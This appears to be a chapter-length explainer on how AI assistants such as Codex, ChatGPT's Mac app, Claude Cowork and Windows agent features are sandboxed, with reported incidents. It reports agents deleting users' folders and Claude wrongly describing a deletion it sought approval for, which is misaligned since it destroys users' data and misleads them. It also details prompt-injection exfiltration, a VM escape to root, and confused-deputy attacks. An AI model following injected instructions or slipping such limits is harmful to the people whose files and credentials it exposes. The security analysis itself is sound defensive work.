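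Codex doesn't ask the user or the reviewing model to approve actions that stay inside the sandbox. It can therefore delete everything in a workspace, and a mistake like the one that destroyed Anuraag Gupta's project could happen there too. A programmer would probably recover, because the version history is read-only and contains earlier versions of the files. But someone sorting family photographs is unlikely to have a version history. When Codex starts in a folder without one, it recommends a read-only mode.

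Connectors need a different check because an action in an online service may not involve a command or file on the computer. OpenAI says Codex always requires approval for connector actions labeled destructive. This check depends on the connector's developer labeling actions honestly.

With full access, Codex can do anything its user's account allows. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated cases in which Codex had deleted users' home folders, and in the most common of these, Codex had full access. None of the three modes gives Codex administrator rights. If users want it to run commands with those rights on Windows, OpenAI tells them to start the whole app as an administrator. Commands outside the sandbox would then presumably inherit administrator rights for as long as the app stayed open, whether or not they needed them.

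### Two extra accounts on Windows

When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. People had to approve nearly every command, even ones that only read a file, or give Codex full access.

Wiesen looked at three isolation tools that Windows already had:

- AppContainer restricts an app to resources it has declared in advance. Codex may run any program on a developer's machine, so nobody can write that declaration. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the same difficulty for assistants in general.
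- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine. It would have separated Codex from the files and tools it was supposed to work with, and Windows Home doesn't include it.
- Integrity levels could have confined Codex if it ran at the low level and the workspace had a low label too. But every other low-integrity program on the computer could then have written to the workspace as well.

OpenAI's first design, which it calls "unelevated", needed no administrator rights. It runs commands with a restricted copy of the user's token. Windows lets such a command change a file only if both the user and at least one identity on an extra list in the token have permission to change it. OpenAI created an identity for this list that belongs to no person and gave it write access to the workspace, but not to the protected folders inside it.

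This worked for files but not for the network. Windows Firewall can block a user or a program, but it can't recognize the special identity in a restricted token. A rule against the user would have cut off the user's own browser, and a rule against Python would have affected every Python program on the machine. The unelevated design instead changes settings that many programs check before connecting, which sends their traffic to an address where nothing answers. A program that ignores those settings can still connect. Wiesen called the protection "advisory" and thought it would not stop hostile code.

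OpenAI had Codex create two Windows accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline, so that firewall rules could identify sandboxed commands by account. Each command runs under one of these accounts, still with a restricted token, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from the offline account. Creating accounts and firewall rules requires administrator rights, so a separate setup program shows an elevation prompt. The main Codex program continues to run under the user's account with ordinary rights.

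By default, Windows keeps one user out of another's profile, so the new accounts could not at first read much of what Codex needed. The setup program gives them permission to read the real user's profile folder. OpenAI's accounts protect documents from changes but leave most of them readable, whereas the separate account recommended for OpenClaw keeps the owner's documents private.

OpenAI calls this version the "elevated" sandbox because of how the user sets it up, but its commands have fewer rights than the user does. In OpenClaw, an "elevated" command runs outside the sandbox, so anyone who uses both products has to keep the two meanings separate.

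If the user declines the prompt, or an employer's policy blocks the changes, Codex can fall back to the unelevated sandbox, which OpenAI's *Windows* describes as weaker but still useful. The table compares the four arrangements.

| | macOS | Linux | Windows, "elevated" | Windows, "unelevated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account that runs the command | The user's | The user's | A separate low-privilege account | The user's |
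| What limits changes to files | Seatbelt | Bubblewrap | File permissions and a restricted token | File permissions and a restricted token |
| What blocks the network | Seatbelt | Bubblewrap and seccomp | A firewall rule | Settings that a program can ignore |
| Administrator rights for setup | No | Usually, to install bubblewrap | Yes | No |

People who follow Microsoft's advice and work from a standard account can't approve the better sandbox themselves, so they get the fallback's weaker network block unless someone with an administrator's password helps. Cedarville University's *ChatGPT-Sandbox Installation* (2026) describes this problem at the university, where users couldn't run the installation with administrator rights. The university added the sandbox to its software catalog so that they could install it from there.

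Neither Windows version of the sandbox can fully protect a folder that everyone on the computer has permission to change. The extra list in the token includes Windows' Everyone group, so a command trying to change that folder passes both checks. Codex warns users when it finds such a folder, and OpenAI suggests tightening the folder's permissions. OpenAI is also exploring Microsoft Execution Containers for Codex.

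### The alarm over a list of files

In July 2026, after an update to the ChatGPT app for Mac, a user warned on Reddit that the app was bypassing macOS privacy settings. Sohail (2026) reports in *ChatGPT’s Mac App Update Made The AI Agent Provide An Entire List* that the user had asked ChatGPT where some missing projects were, and it had replied with the exact path of a folder on the Mac. The user alleged that the app was going through local files, including hidden ones, and indexing them without authorization. The app did not have Full Disk Access.

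Most of the replies disagreed. One commenter explained that any app without a sandbox can find the user's home folder, because apps keep their settings there, and that macOS requires special permission only for certain places, such as Documents. Another pointed out that OpenAI had replaced the old chat app with one that could run commands. ChatGPT could list files with `ls`, as a person can in Terminal.

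These explanations are very likely right. A folder that someone creates directly in their home folder has no special protection on a Mac, so any unsandboxed program running under their account can list and open its contents. OpenAI's sandbox also allows reading almost everywhere by default. Listing a folder in answer to a question differs from indexing it in the background, and nothing in the user's description establishes that background indexing took place.

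The user's surprise was still reasonable. For years people had given ChatGPT a file by attaching it or pasting in the text, but after an update, the program behind the same icon could look for files on its own. Ordinary user rights also let an app read what is in files, not just their names. Without Full Disk Access, an app can read the SSH keys and cloud service passwords that are often stored in hidden folders in a developer's home folder.

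### Reading and sending Apple Messages

macOS does protect messages. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search and summarize a Mac user's iMessage, SMS and RCS conversations, and write and send replies. According to iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT can now read and send your Apple Messages on Mac*, the plugin is available on every plan, including the free one, but only on Macs with Apple's own processors.

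The plugin relies on existing permissions rather than a special connection built by Apple. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) lists these as Full Disk Access, Accessibility and AppleScript. Accessibility lets an app operate other apps' windows, and AppleScript is a language for sending instructions to other apps. MacRumors (2026) adds that ChatGPT also needs access to the names in the user's contacts.

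Full Disk Access applies to the whole ChatGPT app, not just the plugin. Commands that the app starts generally share it, and Codex's sandbox doesn't stop them from reading files. So someone who grants Full Disk Access to search old texts may also let a coding task read their mail and browsing history.

According to Sataua, OpenAI told Fortune that ChatGPT does not start reading messages when someone installs the plugin, and does not index them. It reads them only when the user asks for something that requires it, such as a summary of one conversation. OpenAI also said the desktop app stores chats on the computer by default, so a message quoted in a chat doesn't automatically end up in OpenAI's cloud storage. If the user chooses to keep the chat in the cloud, the quoted message is stored under the same rules as the rest of the chat and may inform what ChatGPT remembers about the user.

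Even when a chat is stored locally, any text ChatGPT summarizes must first go to OpenAI's servers, where the model runs. By October, OpenAI was also telling users that their messages and the context of a task might be stored in the cloud, even if the task ran on their own computer. This statement covers work in the app generally, and "messages" presumably means those between the user and ChatGPT, but a conversation about someone's texts can easily include the texts. The statement is hard to reconcile with the simpler assurance from August, and someone deciding whether to install the plugin would do better to assume that whatever ChatGPT reads may be stored.

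As a separate safeguard, ChatGPT normally shows the user a message and its recipients and waits for approval before sending it. iClarified (2026) reports that the user can choose "Allow once" or "Always allow sending to this chat". OpenAI warns that the second option removes the user's last chance to review a message, and advises enabling it only if the user accepts the risk. Users can withdraw this approval in Settings.

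The standing approval covers only one conversation, so a stranger who sends an unsolicited text has little to exploit. A group chat is more worrying. Suppose a parent lets ChatGPT reply in a school class's chat without asking each time, and a member, or someone who has taken over a member's phone, posts a prompt injection. The next time the parent asks for a summary, ChatGPT might search other conversations and post what it finds to the whole group without asking for approval.

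ChatGPT's own software makes this check, and OpenAI acknowledges that the app may not show the confirmation when a task has full access. A user who turned on full access for a programming job and then asked about messages in the same task could lose the safeguard without choosing to.

The critics Fortune interviewed worried mostly about the other people in a conversation. Paul Walsh, a security and privacy specialist, called the plugin "one of the most dangerous things I have seen in technology" and compared it to spyware. Walsh accepts that the plugin leaves Apple's encryption intact. That encryption protects messages as they travel between devices, but ChatGPT reads them after they arrive. Senders are not told that another company's software can search their messages. If OpenAI stores copies, hackers or governments might also be able to obtain messages from it that they could not get from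 Apple.

Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, thought "spyware" was "a little too strong", because the plugin is off by default and the user has to grant each permission. But he also saw a "significant risk" in opening a secure channel to outside companies. Proton, which sells encrypted email, raised a separate concern about Full Disk Access.

Richardson seems right about the word. Recipients have always been able to show a message to someone else, and a backup app with Full Disk Access already copies the whole history. Walsh answers that a screenshot exposes one message, whereas the plugin makes years of them searchable in seconds. That difference is real, and no setting on the sender's phone can prevent such a search.

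### How malware could have borrowed ChatGPT's permissions

The more permissions an app has, the more another program gains by controlling it. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a flaw that could have let malware already on a Mac essentially take over the ChatGPT app. Patrick Wardle and colleagues at the Objective-See Foundation, which studies Mac security, had found the flaw. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Mac App Flaw Could Have Let Malware Take Over the App* (2026) summarizes WIRED's report on it.

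Malware could have read the app's stored chats. It could also have made ChatGPT run commands, for example to get into a browser, and the requests would have appeared to come from OpenAI's software. Loupia (2026), in *Une faille de ChatGPT sur Mac exposait vos conversations et vos sessions*, specifically mentions browser sessions, which could give an attacker access to websites where the victim was signed in.

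The ChatGPT app consists of several programs that pass requests to each other. Before acting on a request, they check digital signatures to confirm that it comes from OpenAI's software. Because of a flaw in how they applied this check, malware could send a request through a program that ChatGPT trusted, and ChatGPT would accept the request as its own.

That made ChatGPT a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. The malware had no permission to read protected files, but the user might have given ChatGPT that permission. macOS checks which app requests access, and the request came from the real ChatGPT. Wardle had found a similar weakness in Muse's dictation feature. Prompt injection also turns an assistant into a confused deputy, but this attacker didn't need to fool the model.

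The attack probably needed no administrator rights. The malware and ChatGPT would both have been running under the user's account, and account permissions don't isolate a user's programs from each other. The attack was also meant to exploit access the user had already granted to ChatGPT, rather than to change the system.

On a Windows PC with default settings, malware would gain less from a trick like this, because it can already open most of the user's files directly. A Mac gives each app separate permissions, so malware could have used ChatGPT to reach data it couldn't access itself. How much an attacker could have gained depended on which permissions the user had given ChatGPT. Someone who only chatted with ChatGPT risked mainly those chats, while someone who had installed the Messages plugin had given the app access to nearly every protected file.

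The same app had an earlier, simpler problem. 9to5Mac (2024) reported that the developer Pedro Vieito had found the first ChatGPT app for Mac storing conversations as plain text, outside the standard macOS sandbox, so any program that could open the files could read the chats. OpenAI responded by encrypting the chats. This encryption helps against a program that copies the files, but it can't do much against one that controls the app, since the app must be able to read its own chats.

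An attacker first had to get malware onto the Mac, which was the main limit on the risk. That is a considerable obstacle, but people do install malware by mistake, as OpenClaw users did when they installed skills that put infostealers on their Macs. Exploiting the flaw would have taken little skill; Wardle called it "insanely trivial" and demonstrated it with about a dozen lines of code. WIRED reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against real users, and OpenAI announced the fix on September 25.

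An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company recognized "a need to move faster" on security. Wardle compared AI agents to a building manager who has the keys to every room, and said that AI companies were focusing on new features, each of which gives attackers something else to try. By early October, OpenAI was reviewing another finding from Wardle, about the connection between ChatGPT and Dots, its always-on assistant.

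Users can't inspect an app for flaws of this kind, but they can limit the permissions that malware could borrow from it. Someone who has stopped using the Messages plugin can turn off ChatGPT's Full Disk Access in System Settings. Removing the plugin may not withdraw this permission, because macOS gave it to the whole app. In macOS 27.3, users can also give ChatGPT access to particular folders instead, so malware that took over the app could reach fewer protected files.

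## Claude Cowork: code in a virtual machine, file access outside it

OpenAI's sandbox restricts Codex's commands on the computer's own operating system. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, instead runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A command that damages that system leaves the real computer working. But Cowork also has to read and change the user's real files, and its file tools run outside the virtual machine.

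Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026 as a program that ran on the user's computer. Since October 6, new tasks on individual plans have run on Anthropic's servers. Older tasks still use the local design, as do companies that have kept it. Cloud tasks use part of that design to reach files on a computer.

### Two routes to the user's files

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes two parts of a local session. The agent loop, which sends the conversation to the model and carries out the actions that come back, runs directly on the computer. There it reads and writes files, fetches web pages and runs local connectors. Shell commands and any code Claude writes run in a Linux virtual machine. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, separates the virtual machine from the computer's own operating system. The hypervisor is Apple's virtualization software on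 a Mac and Microsoft's Hyper-V on Windows.

The agent loop is part of Claude Desktop and runs under the user's account. Only Claude Desktop's own rules limit it to the folders the user has connected, so a mistake in the app's check could expose the rest of the user's documents to Cowork's file tools. In Codex, by contrast, the operating system enforces the limits on what commands can change.

Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* explains that in the first, stricter version of Cowork, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, as an ordinary Linux user. No program outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant it an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether. Anthropic therefore moved the loop outside so that Claude could still respond and help find the fault.

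Anthropic says the move had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses Claude's code can reach. That seems right for code, but the file tools lost a barrier that didn't depend on Claude Desktop checking each request correctly.

Local connectors also moved out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them need to work with databases or other programs on the computer. Anthropic treats them like any other software a user might choose to install. A malicious connector could presumably read files in folders the user never connected to Cowork.

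Anthropic chose a virtual machine because of who uses Cowork. Claude Code at first relied on users to approve commands, and programmers can usually tell what a command will do. An office worker probably can't judge a shell command that finds and deletes every temporary file, so asking for approval would offer little protection.

### Renaming a folder of invoices

Suppose someone using a local session on a Mac connects a folder called Invoices and asks Claude to put each invoice's date at the start of its file name. Claude reads a few invoices, then writes a script to rename all the invoices.

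| Step | What carries it out | Whose rights it has | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the folder | Claude Desktop | The user's | The user's choice, and any company list of allowed folders |
| Read some invoices | File tools in the agent loop | The user's | Claude Desktop's folder rules |
| Write the script | The model, on Anthropic's servers | None on the Mac | It can only send back text |
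| Run the script | Linux in the virtual machine | A Linux user with few rights, created for the session | Linux's own rules, with the hypervisor around them |
| Change the file names | The software that shares the folder with the virtual machine | The Mac user's | Which folders it shares, and whether it allows changes |

None of these steps requires administrator rights. The script runs in isolation, but the new names appear in the user's real folder.

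Nothing in the table checks that the script is correct. If the script names invoices only by date, one could overwrite another with the same date, much as happened with Anuraag Gupta's files. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Claude needs the user's explicit permission before it permanently deletes files. A script that overwrites a file by mistake might not trigger the permission request, because it contains no deletion command. The request also didn't save Nick Davidov's photographs, because he approved a deletion that Claude had described wrongly.

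The mode determines how often Claude stops for other approvals. In Manual mode, the user reviews actions such as sending something through a connector. Auto mode replaces most of those requests with an automated check, which Anthropic acknowledges can miss risky actions. Skip mode removes both the requests and the check, except for connector tools the user has set to "Always ask".

### Root in the virtual machine

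One of the invoices might contain a prompt injection that gets Claude to run hostile code. If that code exploits a flaw in Linux, it could gain root access inside the virtual machine and read or delete anything on the machine's virtual disk.

Root access inside the virtual machine doesn't make the code an administrator on the Mac. Root privileges apply only under the kernel that grants them, and the virtual machine has its own kernel, separate from the one that runs macOS. To install a driver on the real computer, the code would have to get through the hypervisor or exploit a program outside the virtual machine that acts on the code's behalf. On a Linux computer, the Docker containers that OpenClaw can use offer less separation because they share the computer's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

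On Windows, the virtual machine runs under a special account from a group that Windows reserves for virtual machines, according to Anthropic. Installing Cowork requires administrator rights. Without an administrator's approval, the setup program may offer an older version of Claude Desktop that doesn't include Cowork. Once an administrator installs the full version for everyone on the computer, standard users can run it.

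Anthropic lists six main ways it isolates the virtual machine. Two work from outside the machine's Linux kernel and would still hold if an attacker gained root access. The other four depend on that kernel, so an attacker with root access could presumably get around them. The user's credentials are meant to stay in the real computer's password store, and the virtual machine gets only a limited token for the session. An attacker with root access would find that token and whatever is in the shared folders.

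### Shared folders contain the real files

When a user shares a folder with the virtual machine, code running there works on the original files, not copies. If that code deletes a file, the file disappears from the user's disk.

Anthropic can share a folder in three ways: read-only, with all changes allowed, or with all changes except deletion. These limits are useful because they don't depend on the model's judgment. But renaming invoices, for example, requires permission to change files, and a faulty script with that permission could overwrite them with meaningless data.

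The risk therefore depends heavily on which folder the user connects. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* explains that people can connect any folder their account can open, unless their company restricts the choice. Someone who connects their whole home folder instead of just their invoices folder may also be sharing SSH keys and years of documents, and the virtual machine does little to protect any of it.

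A symbolic link, which resembles a Windows junction, could also lead out of a connected folder. Anthropic says its check on allowed folders uses the link's actual target.

Users can also attach standing instructions to a connected folder, and Claude can update them during a session. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in those instructions can return in later sessions, as with OpenClaw's memory files, and a fresh virtual machine would not remove it.

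### Files sent out through an allowed address

The security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* two days after Cowork's release. The company connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents, uploaded a Word file with hidden instructions, and asked Cowork to analyze the documents. Cowork followed the hidden instructions and, without showing an approval request, sent a loan estimate containing financial details and partial Social Security numbers to an attacker's account.

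The virtual machine blocked connections to almost every internet address. But the list of permitted addresses included Anthropic's own service, which lets customers upload files (Willison, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, January 14, 2026). The attacker's instructions included the key to a different Anthropic account. The network filter checked the destination address but not which account would receive the file.

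PromptArmor demonstrated this attack with Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In another test, Opus 4.5, which resists injections better, also sent out customer records. PromptArmor says the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying weakness in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it.

The virtual machine stayed isolated from the computer, and the folder limit restricted the attacker to files the user had shared. The network limit failed to stop the attacker from getting those files. Administrator rights made no difference, since Cowork already had permission to read the loan estimate.

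Anthropic said in its May post that software inside the virtual machine now intercepts requests to Anthropic's service and rejects any without the session's own token. It also concluded that allowing an address means allowing everything a program can do there. The fix closes this route, but that conclusion also applies to every other address on the list and to any connector that can send a message.

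Training the model to resist injections might not stop such an attack either. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts, apparently because the request came from its own user. In Cowork, code in the virtual machine should not be able to open a credentials file unless the user has shared its folder.

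### A folder limit that depended on Linux

In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI reported that Claude could escape Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, Cowork's local mode gave the virtual machine a writable connection to the Mac's file system that extended beyond the user's chosen folder. Only root inside the virtual machine was supposed to be able to use this connection. The researchers had Claude exploit a known Linux flaw to become root, and Claude could then read and write files across the user's account without a permission prompt.

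TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* notes that these files could include SSH keys and cloud credentials. A fix for the Linux flaw had been available since mid-June, but a virtual machine keeps its own copy of Linux, which needs updating separately from macOS.

Code running as root in the virtual machine still had only an ordinary user's permissions on the Mac, so it could not change the system or open other users' private files. The folder limit failed because it depended on Linux preventing Claude from gaining root access. If the Mac had shared only the connected folder with the virtual machine, an attacker who became root could not have reached the Mac's other files.

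The finding also fits poorly with Anthropic's May post, which says the first version shared only the chosen folder and a settings folder. The local mode the researchers tested evidently shared more. Anthropic closed their report as informative, according to The Next Web. That response seems too relaxed for a flaw that let Claude reach almost everything the folder limit was supposed to protect.

### The service that manages the virtual machine

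On Windows, a background service starts the virtual machine and passes commands to it. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes an attack on this service that the security company Armadin published on July 1, 2026. The service accepted commands only from programs with Anthropic's digital signature. Armadin ran its own code inside Claude Desktop, which has that signature, so the service accepted its commands.

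This made the service a confused deputy, much like the ChatGPT app that Patrick Wardle tricked. Armadin could run commands as root in the virtual machine and turn off its network filter. The "full sandbox escape" in the headline led from an inner sandbox into the rest of the virtual machine, but not past the hypervisor to the real computer.

Armadin had reported the problem on March 20. Four days later, Anthropic replied that it did not qualify as a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. This is reasonable, since malware running as the user can read that user's files without Cowork. But an attacker could still use the virtual machine to hide, because, as Armadin pointed out, security software on the computer has trouble monitoring what happens inside it.

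The same service also had a flaw that gave the attacker more rights than the user had, which Anthropic's argument would not excuse. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-44470 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, the service ran as SYSTEM, a Windows account with more power over the machine than an ordinary administrator's. The service created files in a folder that the user could change, but it didn't check whether someone had replaced the folder with a junction, which is a link to another folder. A program without administrator rights could therefore make the service create a file almost anywhere on the computer, which an attacker could use as a step toward full control. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.3834.0.

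In this case, a weakness in a component meant to help contain the assistant put the administrator boundary at risk. Anthropic's engineers had learned a similar lesson from other incidents, in which the established isolation software held up but the parts they wrote themselves had flaws.

### Operating other apps directly

Claude uses the mouse and keyboard outside the virtual machine. Anthropic introduced computer use on the Mac in March 2026 and brought it to Windows on April 3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). Claude tries a connector first, then a browser, and operates the screen only if neither can do the task.

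Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that there is no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications. When Claude clicks Save in a spreadsheet program, the program writes the file with the user's permissions, so it can save to any folder the user can write to, even one the user never connected to Cowork.

The main safeguard is that Claude needs the user's approval before it first uses an app. Users can also block specific apps, and Anthropic blocks some investment and cryptocurrency apps by default. On a Mac, Claude also needs the Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions.

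Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, which covers the same feature in Claude Code, describes finer limits. Claude can only look at browsers, can click but not type in a terminal, and has full control of most other apps. Before the user approves certain powerful apps, a warning explains what approval would allow. For Finder, the Mac's file manager, the warning is that Claude could read or write any file.

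Computer use can bypass the folder limit. For example, if the person with the invoices approves Finder, Claude could use it to rename them without a script. It could also open the folder next to Invoices, and neither the virtual machine nor the connected-folder rules would prevent it.

Claude Desktop enforces most of these distinctions, although the separate app controls in macOS 27.3 should let the system enforce more of them.

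Giving Claude access to one app can also affect another. If Claude clicks a link in a mail program, the link may open in Chrome, even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the page from opening. Claude also works from screenshots, so private information visible on the screen may go to the model.

Computer use doesn't give Claude administrator rights, and Windows' default protections for elevation prompts and elevated programs still apply. But a person's mail and spreadsheet programs run with ordinary rights, so those protections don't cover them.

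### Which tasks moved to Anthropic's servers

TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* reported that in July 2026 Anthropic made the cloud the default for Cowork but still supported local sessions. On October 6, Anthropic removed the local option for new tasks on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says that tasks people had already started on a computer can continue there. Anyone who wants new tasks to run locally has to use Claude Code.

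An organization on a Team or Enterprise plan can turn off cloud sessions and keep the local version. Where both are available, a session can't switch between them after it starts, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*.

In a cloud session, the agent loop and the renaming script both run in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. To read an invoice, Claude sends a request to Claude Desktop on the user's computer. The app checks that the file is in a connected folder and that the user's permissions allow the action, then sends a copy. Claude also has to go through the app to change the original, and it can't reach the folder if the app is closed.

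This moves the code off the user's computer. Someone who became root in the cloud sandbox would not gain the direct route to the Mac's files that Accomplish AI found, and could not use the Windows service to gain SYSTEM rights. But Claude Desktop still runs under the user's account. Its own rules are now the main protection for the local files, and a mistake in them would matter as much as before.

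The move also sends more of the user's data off the computer. In a local session, the model receives the text of any invoice it reads, but a script could rename a thousand invoices without sending their contents anywhere. In the cloud, any file a script processes has to be on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic deletes the copies when the user deletes the session, though removing a task from its storage can take up to 30 days.

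Cloud sessions are tied to the user's Claude account, so someone can start a task on a desktop and direct it later from a phone while the desktop app stays open. A thief who gets into the account might therefore be able to reach connected folders without knowing the computer's password. Companies can reduce this risk by requiring people to register trusted devices and sign in again regularly.

### What a company can restrict

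The list of allowed folders is probably a company's most useful control over local files. Employees can connect only folders inside the listed locations, and an empty list blocks all local folders. Inside a permitted folder, Claude can still read and change every file that the employee can.

On Windows, a company can store this list in a machine-wide section of the registry that only administrators can change. An employee with a standard account can't remove the restriction, and neither can an assistant running under that account. Both could, however, remove a rule from a settings file that the user owns, such as the one Amp rewrote.

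Enterprise customers can also mark a folder "Read only", but Anthropic's *Enterprise configuration for Claude Desktop* states that this restricts only Claude's file tools. In the part of the app that runs Claude Code, shell commands and connectors can still change the folder. Claude Desktop also ignores the setting for folders that contain its own data, such as a home folder.

Companies can turn off local connectors too. They have to block desktop extensions separately, because extensions can start their own connectors. If they do both, cloud sessions can still use the desktop app's file tools, but not programs that might reach beyond the connected folders. Another setting turns Cowork off altogether.

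By default on Windows, a user can connect a shared network drive for Claude's file tools to use, but commands in the virtual machine can't reach it. Claude can't connect the drive on its own. A faulty script in the virtual machine therefore can't directly damage a department's shared files, though the file tools could still change them one at a time.

The isolation that contains Claude also makes it harder to monitor, because it hides Claude's commands from the software many companies install on each computer to detect attacks. Anthropic at first offered event logs, which administrators could collect afterward. It is now testing a way to run a company's own monitoring software in Cowork. Software installed on the employee's computer still cannot monitor cloud sessions, so companies have to rely on the records Anthropic provides for those sessions.

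## Windows agent accounts and execution containers

OpenAI and Anthropic each built their own way to confine an assistant on Windows. Since late 2025, Microsoft has been adding Windows features that any developer can use to do this. The agent workspace gives an assistant its own account. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) let a developer list the files and network addresses that a program may use, and the operating system enforces the list. Both features give an assistant fewer rights than the user normally has, whereas administrator protection creates a hidden account with more.

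### An account for the assistant

Microsoft introduced the agent workspace together with Copilot Actions, an experimental feature in which the Copilot assistant clicks, types and scrolls in a person's apps to do tasks such as organizing files or sending email. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the workspace, which the company began releasing in November 2025 to Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows.

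Each assistant runs in its own session under an agent account, a standard account separate from the user's. A session is the desktop, clipboard and set of running programs that Windows creates when someone signs in. Several people can be signed in to one PC at once, each in a separate session, and the workspace separates the assistant from the user in the same way. Copilot can fill in a spreadsheet on its own desktop while the user writes a letter on theirs. Testers who tried to shut down the PC during such a task could get a warning that someone else was still using it.

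Programs the assistant starts under the agent account run with that account's token, so the assistant initially has no access to the user's SSH keys, browser data or documents.

Windows can give the agent account permission to read and change six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. If the user has moved one of these folders elsewhere on the disk, the permission applies to the new location. The accounts that OpenAI creates for Codex on Windows can read nearly the whole profile but can change files only in the workspace.

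The agent account also has whatever access Windows gives to everyone, so it can open folders available to all signed-in users, such as the public ones, and run any app installed for all users. To keep an app away from the assistant, someone has to install it only for particular people. An app that the assistant opens probably starts without the user's settings and sign-ins, because those are usually in the user's own profile. A mail program, for example, would then open with no mailbox.

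Since December 2025, connectors that developers have registered with Windows also run inside the workspace by default, and Windows gets the user's permission before an assistant uses one. This is stricter than Claude Cowork, whose local connectors run outside the virtual machine with the user's full rights.

The workspace is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to every user of the PC. The setting lets Windows create agent accounts when an assistant needs them, but doesn't start an assistant. Someone who works from a standard account, as Microsoft advises, therefore needs an administrator's help to get the extra protection. The same is true of Codex's better Windows sandbox.

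### From one switch to separate consent

At first, if an administrator had turned the feature on, Windows gave an agent account access to all six folders whenever its assistant needed files from the profile. The only way to withdraw that access was to turn the whole feature off, which someone with a standard account presumably couldn't do themselves. Someone who wanted Copilot to sort their downloads therefore also had to give it access to any tax returns in Documents.

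Microsoft released the feature with a warning that models may produce unexpected results and that "cross-prompt injection", its term for prompt injection through documents or the screen, could lead to stolen data or installed malware. Security specialists criticized the company that November for releasing a feature whose dangers it could not yet contain.

The criticism was reasonable because those six folders hold most of the files a person would mind losing. The separate account usefully protected the user's keys and saved sessions, but it left family photographs about as exposed as under the user's own account.

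In December 2025, Microsoft changed the default in a new test version of Windows so that Windows prompts the user for consent when an assistant requests files in the six folders. Each assistant has its own page in Settings, where the user can always allow access, require a prompt every time, or refuse access. Permission for one assistant doesn't carry over to another.

This fixes the worst part of the original design. However, each of the three options apparently covers all six folders together, so a user still can't share Downloads and keep Documents private. None of the options is read-only, and Full Disk Access on a Mac has the same shortcoming.

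An agent account would probably have limited the damage in some of the accidents of 2025 and 2026, but not all. If Codex had been running under one when it deleted users' home folders, it would have deleted its own home folder instead, and the users would probably have lost little. An agent account would not have protected Tassos M's photographs, which were on a second drive that every signed-in account can normally change. Nick Davidov's case involved a Mac, but on Windows the desktop that Claude was tidying would have been one of the six shared folders.

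### Execution containers

MXC is a more general tool, an open-source library that developers build into their own products. Users therefore cannot turn it on in Settings to confine an existing assistant. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of MXC on June 2, and the finished version followed on October 7.

A developer describes the limits once, in a standard format, and MXC translates them into the operating system's existing controls. It uses Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux, as Codex does. *Microsoft посадила ИИ на короткий поводок. Windows получила цифровые клетки* (Antipov, 2026) lists AppContainer among the Windows tools MXC relies on.

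Windows has two main types of isolation. Process isolation runs a program in the user's own session but restricts which files and network addresses it can reach. It doesn't need a virtual machine, so commands start quickly, which suits a coding assistant that runs many short ones. Session isolation gives the assistant a separate account and session, much like the agent workspace. Microsoft intends it for long jobs that involve many programs or require a desktop.

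A coding assistant would use process isolation roughly like this:

1. The model proposes a command, such as one that builds a project.
2. The assistant's software sends MXC a request containing the command, the type of container and the limits.
3. MXC checks the request, sets up the container and starts the command in it.
4. When the command tries to open a file or a connection, the operating system applies the limits. If they don't allow the action, it fails.

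According to Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026), the limits can specify which folders the command may only read, which it may also change, and which it may not open. They can also block the network except for listed destinations and restrict the clipboard and access to the display.

OpenAI rejected AppContainer for Codex because nobody could declare in advance what Codex would need. MXC partly avoids this problem because the limits come with each request, so the assistant's software can allow one folder for the first command and a different folder for the next. The software still has to work out which folder each task needs, and MXC cannot check whether the choice is correct.

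### A website and its server

Microsoft's main example, in the October announcement *Microsoft Execution Containers*, is a coding assistant that someone has asked to update a website. To do the job, the assistant has to edit the site's code and run the tools that build and test it. It may also need to look at the configuration of the live server to understand how the site is published, but it has no reason to change that configuration. The developer could set limits like these:

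| | Can the assistant read or run it? | Can the assistant change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The website's code | Yes | Yes |
| Tools for building and testing | Yes | No |
| The server's configuration | Yes | No |
| Everything else | No | No |

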